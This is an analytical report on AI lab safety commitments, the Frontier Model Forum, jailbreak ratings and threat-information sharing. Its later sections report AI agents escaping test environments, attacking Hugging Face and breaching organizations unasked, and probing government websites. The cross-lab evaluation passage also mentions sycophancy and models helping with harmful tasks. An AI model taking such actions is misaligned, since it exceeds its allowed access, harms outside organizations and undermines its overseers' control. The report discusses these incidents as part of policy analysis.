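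Anthropic made the strongest commitment. In the first version of its policy, published in September 2023, it accepted that it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment if adequate safeguards weren't ready before its models reached the next capability level.

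That promise was never quite as firm as it seemed. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, pointed out in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that earlier versions of the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. Still, Anthropic would have had to change its policy to continue, and it made that change in February 2026.

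### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding. For example, before a company continues with a model that could help experts develop new biological weapons, it should make a strong argument that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights will make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

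It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. In version 3.0, "highly capable" means that the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
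- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic doesn't have to delay if a rival is close and has weak safeguards, or if it can't tell how good a rival's safeguards are. Amodei has described US companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so one of these two cases may apply most of the time. A model that could help make biological weapons but couldn't speed up research this much would not trigger either promise, although Anthropic says it will keep its ASL-3 protections against such misuse.

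Anthropic did add some obligations to explain its decisions. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it goes ahead with a model despite a high overall level of risk, and does so partly on the grounds that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and explain the benefits of continuing. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps govern the company.

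Later versions kept the same conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations. It also revises the definition of a highly capable model to one that can either replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or contribute to a doubling in the rate of AI progress. AI tools that merely keep progress from slowing down do not count. METR's *Published company policies* still listed version 3.4 as the latest in November 2026.

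It is debatable whether Anthropic's policy is consistent with what it signed in Seoul. The policy now lets Anthropic continue with a high-risk model as long as the model adds little to the risk from everyone else's, whereas the Seoul signatories agreed to stop when they could not keep a model's risk below their thresholds. Anthropic's best defense is that the Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain why, as Anthropic did. But if companies can also use that permission to remove the commitment to halt, the Seoul promise never bound them to much.

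### The reasons for the change and the critics' reply

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the world depends on all AI developers together. It says that if one company pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

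Anthropic also found its thresholds less clear than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue confidently that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are already available. This uncertainty made it hard for Anthropic to persuade other companies or governments to act when it reached a threshold.

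Finally, the company argued that it might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organization, found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its pause promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that they were easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

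Unclear thresholds are a reason to write clearer ones, or to set them lower so that a company stops while it is still unsure, but not to make the halt depend on competitors. The argument that some safeguards are out of reach is even weaker on its own, because the Seoul signatories promised to stop in exactly that situation.

The argument about rivals is therefore the crucial one. It depends on how much risk Anthropic's models add when comparable models already exist, and on whether a pause by one leading company would persuade other companies to pause or governments to step in. Nobody has measured either factor. If the models add little risk and a pause would persuade neither companies nor governments, pausing alone achieves little. But Anthropic is one of the leading companies, and each new model it releases gives its rivals something to catch up with.

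The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change it made in version 3.0. Tech Trenches' complaint that Anthropic had made a pledge it would never have to keep also applies here. The complaint is fair in the more common case where several companies are close together and at least one is careless, but it is a little too strong overall because Anthropic could gain a clear lead and would then have to delay.

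### Whether conditional promises can still coordinate

A promise that depends on rivals can still support cooperation. If companies A and B each promise to halt as long as the other does, they can keep their promises by both halting, but also by both continuing. This is the assurance problem again, and the outcome depends largely on what each company must do when it isn't sure whether the other will halt.

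If every frontier company adopted OpenAI's clause, none would have grounds to weaken its safeguards until it had confirmed that a rival had released a dangerous system without comparable ones. Anthropic's promise is to delay when all of its close rivals are safe, and it would not require a company to delay until that company had strong evidence that each of them was. If every company made this promise instead, five companies that were all willing to wait could all keep going because none could prove that the others were careful.

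Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a company has four close rivals and, for each one, an independent 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence that the rival is safe. The chance that it gets this evidence for all four, and so has to match their safeguards, is about 41 percent. Under OpenAI's clause, if each rival has an independent 5 percent chance of being caught releasing a dangerous system without safeguards, there is about an 81 percent chance that none is caught and the original requirements stay in force. The rivals could be equally careful in both cases, but the clauses differ in what a company may assume about a rival when it lacks evidence.

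OpenAI's clause has a weakness of its own, since one careless company can lower the standard for everyone. If safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, most companies are at 8, and one company releases a dangerous model at 3, the others may in principle drop to just above 3, provided this adds no meaningful risk. They can't legitimately go lower, because each has promised to stay more protective than the company that went first. That first company could set off the decline without having signed the Seoul commitments.

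If every company adopted Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead, only the leader would have to wait, and only until a rival came close. A leader three months ahead would wait about three months at most if its rivals kept up their speed. That would limit the pace and give the leader time for safety work, but once the companies were level, none of them would have to wait.

Conditional promises also work better when companies agree on what counts as dangerous. If company A sets a lower threshold than company B, A may see B's release as reckless while B believes it has kept its word. A could then weaken its safeguards in response to a violation that B never intended. Shared thresholds, and one evaluator applying the same tests to every company, would make such misunderstandings less likely.

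Each company currently decides for itself whether its rivals have been careless enough to release it from its promise, and it saves time and money by deciding that they have. OpenAI would have to announce that decision, and Anthropic would have to defend its reasoning in a published report. In some cases, Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviewers, who can publicly disagree with the report but can't overrule the company.

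## The Frontier Model Forum

The companies that signed the White House pledge on July 21, 2023, promised to join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Five days later, four of them (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) announced their own, the Frontier Model Forum. It gave them a permanent organization for working together on safety practices, which neither the White House pledge nor the later Seoul commitments provided.

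### Aims, governance and money

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three aims: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum focuses on severe risks to public safety, especially from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

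The Forum is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations. Such groups are allowed to lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it. It does answer government requests for comment, and did so five times between September 2024 and March 2026.

In the Frontier Model Forum's founding announcement, *Our purpose*, the companies said they would set up an executive board and an advisory board with a range of backgrounds and perspectives. The Forum's current description of its governance mentions only an executive director, Chris Meserole, and an operating board of representatives from the member companies. Each of the six members has one seat on the operating board, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Five of the six representatives have job titles in policy, public affairs or responsible AI, so they presumably don't decide when their companies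 start training a model.

Member fees fund the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million, or about $500,000 per member, in 2025. That is enough to run working groups and publish reports, but inspecting the training of frontier models at six companies would probably require much more.

### Who belongs

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), written testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026, still listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum had announced no others by September.

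xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia are therefore absent, although both signed the White House accord that month, as Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported. xAI's absence matters more for coordination on pace, because it is one of the five US frontier companies. Even if all six members agreed on a limit, xAI could keep going.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists three criteria for joining. A company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, that it has a record of safety work, and that it will take part in and help fund the Forum's activities for at least three years.

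The Forum defines a frontier model broadly enough to admit companies that are somewhat behind the leaders. The model has to outperform every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of dangerous capabilities. In December 2026, for example, a company could qualify with a model that outperformed every model already in wide use by December 2025, even if several newer models had overtaken it.

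The safety criterion has more to do with pace. A company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for managing them, and support outside evaluations and research. It must also give evidence that its safety reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". The criterion requires only that a delay be possible. The Forum doesn't specify which test result should cause one or how long it should last, and the criterion doesn't mention stopping training.

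The membership criteria are another possible explanation for the high scores of Forum members in the 2025 study of the White House commitments. The Forum looks for companies that already publish guidelines and support outside testing, so Amazon and Meta may have scored well because of practices they had to demonstrate before joining.

### What the Forum has published

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports from October 2023 to July 2026. The table gives the main ones on evaluations, thresholds and safeguards.

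| Subject | Issue briefs | Technical reports |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Early best practices (July 2024); types of tests before deployment and of biological tests (December 2024); tests in several languages (July 2026) | Assessing dangerous capabilities (April 2025); assessments by third parties (August 2025) |
| Thresholds | Thresholds in safety frameworks (February 2025); biological thresholds (May 2025) | Types of risk and thresholds (June 2025) |
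| Safeguards and security | Basic security practices (July 2024); safeguards against biological misuse (July 2025); security of AI agents (June 2026) | Safeguards for models and systems (June 2025); managing cyber risks (February 2026) |

Most of these documents seem to record what members were already doing. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes itself as "a snapshot of current practices". *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) covers safeguards that members already use or are researching, along with their known limitations. Neither report requires members to change their practices.

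Safety frameworks are a harder case, because every member now has one and the Forum claims a "key role in pioneering" them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) adds that all the members' frameworks identify advanced cyber threats as a key risk. But Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and the Seoul signatories promised in May 2024 to write their own. The Forum published its first brief on what a framework should contain in November 2024. The brief may have helped companies that were still writing theirs before the February 2025 deadline, but the Forum did not originate the idea or set the deadline.

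The Forum often left disagreements among its members unresolved. To judge how dangerous a model is, a company has to decide what baseline to compare it with. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this an open question that might benefit from a common approach. Six months later, OpenAI and Meta were still using different baselines, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

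The Forum found more agreement on biological weapons. Its May 2025 brief described an "emerging industry consensus" on the point at which a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. That description has some support, since Anthropic and OpenAI both set a threshold at helping people with little expertise. But the brief reported a consensus that was already forming, and the members' frameworks continued to define the threshold differently.

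Writing down common practice can still be useful. A company with weak tests can learn what its rivals do, and outsiders can ask why it does less. But someone has to make the comparison, and the Forum doesn't publish a score or a list of which members follow each practice.

### The jailbreak rating

The Forum's clearest attempt to set a new standard is a system for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compared it to CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws.

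Without a common rating, one company may treat a jailbreak as an emergency while another ignores it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a rating that combines scores in four categories: how much capability an attacker gains, how wide a range of capabilities the jailbreak unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Suppose one jailbreak gets a model to explain a well-known software flaw, and another reliably gets it to write working attacks on many kinds of systems. The second should score higher in the first two categories. If it is also public and needs no special skill, it should score high in all four.

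Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic had published a draft with four very similar criteria by early July, so the Forum's version probably grew out of one member's work. Even so, turning one company's draft into a shared method goes further than describing what each company already does.

It is too early to say whether members will adopt the jailbreak rating. Version 1.0 came out in November 2026, and the Forum is taking comments until December 21. It also plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, since the scores would not be comparable otherwise. Representatives of five members praised the rating in the announcement, but none promised to use it. The announcement included no statement from Meta. To show that the rating had become a standard, members would have to publish scores or set deadlines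 for fixing the most serious jailbreaks.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's founders created the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with the philanthropic donors Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The fund totals $12 million and was set up to pay for outside research.

The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round, which opened in April 2024. The recipients worked on biological safety tests, methods for addressing dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behavior by AI systems. The second round, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The two rounds total about $9.2 million, less than the "more than $10m" that the Forum says it has allocated through the fund. Smaller grants outside the two rounds may explain the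 difference.

The Forum's annual report describes the work of two recipients:

- SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, built the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions, many of which use original photographs and microscope images, test whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Companies, regulators and academic researchers can use it.
- Nemesys Insights developed about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models could help with bacterial weapons. When the report came out in December 2025, the group had not yet released the prompts because it was still reviewing whether they were too dangerous to publish.

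These grants probably produced more new work than the Forum's reports did. A company has little reason to pay for a test that its rivals can use for free, so a shared fund can support work that no single member would. Other organizations can also run the virology test on a member's model without relying on the company's own questions.

The fund has become less independent, though. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, managed it until announcing in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum then took over, so an association run by AI companies now manages grants for research that may reveal problems with those companies' models. Nothing suggests that the Forum has steered money away from such research, but that would be easier to rule out with an outside manager. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles to safety research.

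### What it cannot do

Nothing the Forum has made public gives it the power to inspect members, penalize them or publish findings about them. A company has to provide evidence of its safety practices to join, but the published criteria don't cover later checks or a procedure for expelling a member. The membership agreements may contain terms that aren't public, but a rival outside the Forum couldn't rely on those.

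The Forum's structure would make enforcement difficult even if it had the power to enforce rules. The companies it would investigate fund it through fees and sit on its board. If OpenAI broke a shared rule, its own representative would be one of the six people overseeing the response. The other five would work for OpenAI's competitors or business partners, so OpenAI could reasonably doubt their impartiality.

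The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how little the Forum does in public when a member has a serious safety failure. As of September 10, the Forum's publication list contained nothing about the incident. Members may have discussed it and learned from it through the private channel set up under a 2025 information-sharing agreement, but the public could not tell whether the Forum had asked OpenAI to change anything.

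In September 2026, Forum members Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a separate organization to set standards, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### What it has said about pace

The Forum does not appear to have taken a public position on slowing AI development. No publication it had listed by September 2026 has a title about pace, though a May 2024 brief covers measuring the computing power used in training, which some limits on pace would require. Its November announcement of the jailbreak rating describes future work on safeguards and cyber tests but doesn't mention slowing down.

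Meserole came close to the subject in his June testimony, when he argued that the hacking abilities of the latest models were "on trend" and should not have surprised anyone. Early in 2025, researchers had predicted that the best models would score 87 percent on a programming benchmark by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80 percent at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's later Mythos model scored 93 percent. Meserole concluded that governments and companies should strengthen their defenses, share more information and develop better tests.

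A predictable trend can still be too fast for safety work to keep up with, and Meserole did not address that possibility. He said he would refrain from advocating specific policies, in line with the Forum's rule against lobbying. That rule might explain why he didn't ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development, but it wouldn't obviously stop the Forum from helping its own members discuss a limit. Antitrust law is a more likely obstacle. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what security information companies may share under existing law, and an agreement to slow down would raise harder legal questions than information sharing. The members may also disagree about pace. We can't infer from the Forum's silence which explanation is right, or that its members oppose slowing down.

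### The shared opt-out for websites

AI companies have also agreed on a common practice without the Forum. On October 30, 2026, they announced a shared way for websites to opt out of AI training on their content. A website owner can give all participating companies the same instruction instead of dealing with each separately.

The opt-out was easy to agree on. A company that honors it loses some training data, but every other participant loses the same pages, so their relative positions barely change. No company has to postpone a training run or a release. Even a company that honored the opt-out while its rivals ignored it would lose little as long as few important sites used it. The agreement would be harder to sustain if many valuable sites opted out, because a company that ignored them would then gain a larger advantage.

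Adoption is still incomplete, and the opt-out protects a site only if the owner has set it up, and only from companies that follow it. An owner's server records may show whether a company's crawler, the program that collects web pages, has visited the site, but they can't show whether the company trained its model on a copy of a page that it found elsewhere.

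## Information sharing on threats, model copying and incidents

An agreement on pace would require AI companies to tell each other things they now keep secret. They already exchange some information about threats to their models, mainly through a private channel that the Frontier Model Forum set up in 2025. What they share and withhold gives some idea of how much more they might be willing to exchange.

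### The Forum's agreement

On March 28, 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data.
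- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who may be responsible and what methods they use.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The announcement begins with a promise to share "capability advances", which could mean any improvement, but the third category is much narrower. A company could use the agreement to report that its new model can attack power stations, but not that the model has become much better at accounting.

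The Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on the scope and legal protections for information sharing. It also tested such sharing by briefing researchers at other members on jailbreaks Anthropic had found and on OpenAI's reports about misuse of its models.

The Frontier Model Forum has published only an outline of how a report passes between members. If Anthropic finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, for example, it can collect the prompt, the model's answer, the time of the exchange and an identifier for the suspected user, and the Forum can pass these to the other members. The Forum's *Privacy Notice* says that most of the material is technical and doesn't concern individuals, but that it can include personal data like this, which recipients must keep confidential.

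Recipients may use shared information only for nine purposes, such as improving their tests, strengthening their defenses, preparing for incidents or training a model to close a known safety gap, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). None of the nine allows a company to use a rival's information to make its own models more capable in general.

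That restriction would be hard to enforce fully. A company that learns a rival's model can carry out a new kind of cyberattack also learns something about how advanced the rival is, and its managers can't forget that when they plan their next model. This may be one reason for members to withhold information, which the agreement allows them to share but doesn't require them to.

### What outsiders can learn about its use

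The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including improved safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or dangerous purposes. The update gave no count of reports and no example of a flaw that a member had fixed after a warning. In May the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", again without an example.

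Some of this secrecy is justified, because a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could safely publish the number of reports, how long warnings typically took to reach other members, and how many members had submitted reports. Without such figures, the public can't tell whether the channel carries hundreds of reports a month or one a quarter.

The full agreement is not public, as a commenter noted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't check whether or how the Forum enforces it. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) also found that the details of how the agreement is implemented and used are unclear.

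So far, the channel includes only the Forum's six members, which leaves out xAI. The Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing information with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on this.

### Cooperation against distillation

The best-known use of the channel is against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese developers who were copying their models in violation of the companies' terms of service.

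Bloomberg relied mainly on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' version of the report, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. In February, Anthropic had publicly accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models.

These companies compete for the same customers, but each has good reasons to help the others here. A developer can avoid attention by spreading its requests across several companies. Suppose each company investigates any group of linked accounts that sends more than 100,000 similar prompts a day, and a developer sends 60,000 a day to each of three companies. None of them would investigate on its own, but if they pooled their records, they could see all 180,000.

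The companies also give up little by sharing. If Anthropic tells Google which accounts it suspects of copying Claude, it reveals almost nothing about the next version of Claude. A cheap imitation of Google's model can take customers from Anthropic too, so Anthropic benefits when Google stops the copying. If preparing a warning costs Anthropic $10,000 and saves it $20,000 in lost sales, it should send the warning even if Google never sends one back. This makes sharing much easier to sustain than a slowdown, in which a company may lose heavily if its rivals don't slow down too.

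The companies also make a security argument. In his June testimony to Congress, Meserole said that distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases its model openly, anyone can misuse it. The argument is plausible, but it also suits companies that lose money to copying. An unnamed source familiar with the estimate said US officials put the cost to American labs at billions of dollars a year. As of April, the three companies had not shown how much Chinese progress depends on distillation.

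The companies faced a common adversary but limited what they shared because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. The government sent mixed signals that month. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he was open to "creative solutions" but also wanted to crack down on unlawful collaboration. A week later, the White House promised to promote wider information sharing against distillation, according to Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026).

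US companies were still warning the authorities about distillation attacks in September. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, noted that companies may be able to stop direct attacks but will find it harder to stop developers from buying conversations with their models from third parties. Pooled account records may not help much in that case, because the original requests could have come from ordinary customers.

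Cooperation against distillation could affect pace indirectly. If Chinese developers depend heavily on copying, stopping it would lengthen the American lead and make it less risky for US companies to slow down together. But it would also protect the revenue that US companies use to build their next models, so they might go faster instead.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic let each other test their released models, each using its own internal safety tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests. They published their results in August in two reports, both titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

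Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help simulated users with harmful tasks. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user's request conflicted with them, but were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. In tests designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, which prevented many errors but made the models less useful.

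A rival's tests can find problems that a company's own tests miss. A rival also has little commercial reason to be generous, so Anthropic's favorable verdict on o3 is more convincing than the same verdict from OpenAI would have been.

But the results don't reliably rank the two companies, because each had designed its tests while working on its own models and knew those models better. The exercise also came too late to affect the release of any model it covered, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the reports came out. Neither company had to show the other an unreleased model, which would have revealed much more about its progress.

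### Government channels in late 2026

The US government has several channels for information about AI security, but most deal with cyberattacks and software flaws rather than AI companies' own conduct. In January 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a playbook for companies to voluntarily share information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities (CISA, 2025).

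President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan called for a center to share information about AI security threats. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan gave the job to Homeland Security, the national cyber director's office, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In February 2026 the planned information-sharing center was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue", and a CISA official knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

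The government moved faster on software flaws, launching the Gold Eagle clearinghouse in July 2026. AI developers, security companies and critical infrastructure operators can use it to coordinate repairs of flaws that AI systems find. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle checks reports, removes duplicates and passes confirmed flaws to those who can fix them. Participation is voluntary, and the White House declined to name the companies involved (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

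Meserole testified that many frontier developers also share information voluntarily with federal bodies, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He recommended strengthening existing channels instead of creating new ones, and asked for clearer rules on when the government might have to disclose what companies tell it.

The legal protection for sharing is less secure. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules. Congress passed a short extension of the law to January 2026, and the House then backed another to September, according to FDD (2026). As of November, the law was due to expire in December, CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported. The Department of Homeland Security has also replaced a council in which infrastructure companies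 discussed threats with the government. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* says the new council lacks the old one's liability protections. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill that would ensure antitrust law doesn't deter legitimate cooperation on AI security.

In November, Trump's AI task force discussed national standards, still in preparation, under which AI developers would report safety incidents. CISA, which helps run Gold Eagle, was missing from public discussions of the task force. Experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that its absence could hamper work with infrastructure operators.

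### How long the incidents of 2026 took to come out

Slow disclosure of incidents gave the task force a reason to discuss reporting standards. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and other companies disclosed further cases of agents escaping their test environments. CNA reported that these disclosures often came weeks or months after the incidents, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

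The table's dates for three disclosures come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage of it, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
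|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI published its technical report in late August. |
| Anthropic's models breach three organizations during tests | From April onward | July 30 |
| OpenAI's agents probe US government websites | Summer | Late September |

The attack on Hugging Face became public within days because Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible only on July 20, four days after the announcement, so it could not have given Hugging Face an informed warning before the attack became public. The Forum's channel would not have reached Hugging Face either, because the company was not a member.

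It is unclear whether OpenAI told other Forum members what it had found before it told the public. The agreement would have allowed this, since it covers autonomous behavior by models and lets recipients use reports to prepare for incidents. But neither OpenAI nor the Forum appears to have described any such warning.

The first of Anthropic's breaches took place about three months before the attack on Hugging Face. If Anthropic had noticed it at once and told the other members that a badly configured test had let a model reach real systems, OpenAI might have checked its own tests before July. However, Anthropic may not have known at the time. A company takes time to notice an incident and then takes time to disclose it. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery shortens only the second delay.

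### Why companies share some warnings and not others

Reporting its own agents' escape is riskier for a company than reporting a Chinese developer's accounts, because the company is admitting a failure rather than describing someone else's misconduct. The admission gives rivals something to use against the company when they compete for contracts. It could also drive away customers and help regulators build a case against the company. The FTC's October subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic show that the regulatory risk is real.

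Jailbreaks fall in between. A company that reports one reveals a weakness in its own model, but rivals' models often share the weakness, so the company may get a useful warning in return.

The Forum warned in its May 2026 brief that members will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position. It recommended that sharing a report with other companies not trigger a legal duty to report to the government, and that companies handle near misses and other minor events through voluntary channels. This could make companies more candid with each other, but six companies could then know about a string of near misses while the government and the public did not.

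If the law required every company to report escapes to the government within the same period, no company would look worse just because it was more honest than its rivals. The Forum doesn't oppose such requirements, but it wants precise definitions of what counts as an incident and deadlines that leave time for analysis. Precise definitions would make reports easier to compare. Longer deadlines would make them more accurate, but other companies might repeat the same mistake in the meantime.

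### What companies would have to share to coordinate pace

If companies agreed to slow down, each would want to know whether the others were doing so. That would require at least three kinds of information, which existing arrangements barely cover.

| Information | What it would show | How far existing channels cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Training plans | Whether a company has postponed a run | Outside the Forum's three categories |
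| Computing power | Whether a company is training a larger model than it agreed to | Outside the Forum's three categories |
| Internal capability | How far a company's unreleased models have advanced | The Forum's agreement covers only dangerous capabilities, and only if the company chooses to report them |

Release plans are what companies have most reason to hide from each other. If Anthropic told OpenAI that it planned to release a model in March, OpenAI could release its own in February. Exchanging such plans would also raise harder antitrust questions than exchanging a list of suspicious accounts.

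The Forum's agreement could still influence pace in a small way, because it lets members use shared information to shape their internal safety policies. If Google learned that a rival's model had unexpectedly become capable of dangerous cyberattacks, it could decide to test its own next model for longer. But Google would be making that decision alone, and none of the nine permitted uses covers setting a joint schedule.

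The agreement also doesn't provide the evidence Anthropic would need before its promise to match careful rivals' safeguards took effect. Members can warn each other about flaws, but a company that hears of none at a rival can't tell whether the rival is careful or hasn't reported any.

The government may learn more about a company's models than its rivals do. Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a system through which AI companies would submit advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials would learn about a model's abilities before most customers could use it. But the review would happen near the end of development, too late for officials to learn from it whether a company had delayed the start of training, and the review alone wouldn't give other companies any information.

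*Pacing the Frontier*, which lab employees signed, said in July that tools to coordinate across the frontier did not yet exist, The Decoder reported. In December, according to the commentator Zvi, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that the figure could help companies pace development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better predictions. A steady fall would show that OpenAI's models were improving, but not when it planned to train the next one. Other companies would have to calculate perplexity in the same way on the same text before anyone could compare their progress with OpenAI's.

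## Pauses and delays that single companies imposed on themselves

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their own models had broken into other organizations during security tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

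OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back some training or releases in the months after the attack, without any agreement to do so. These cases therefore show what a company will do alone and whether its rivals then slow down. Google and xAI do not appear to have announced a comparable pause.

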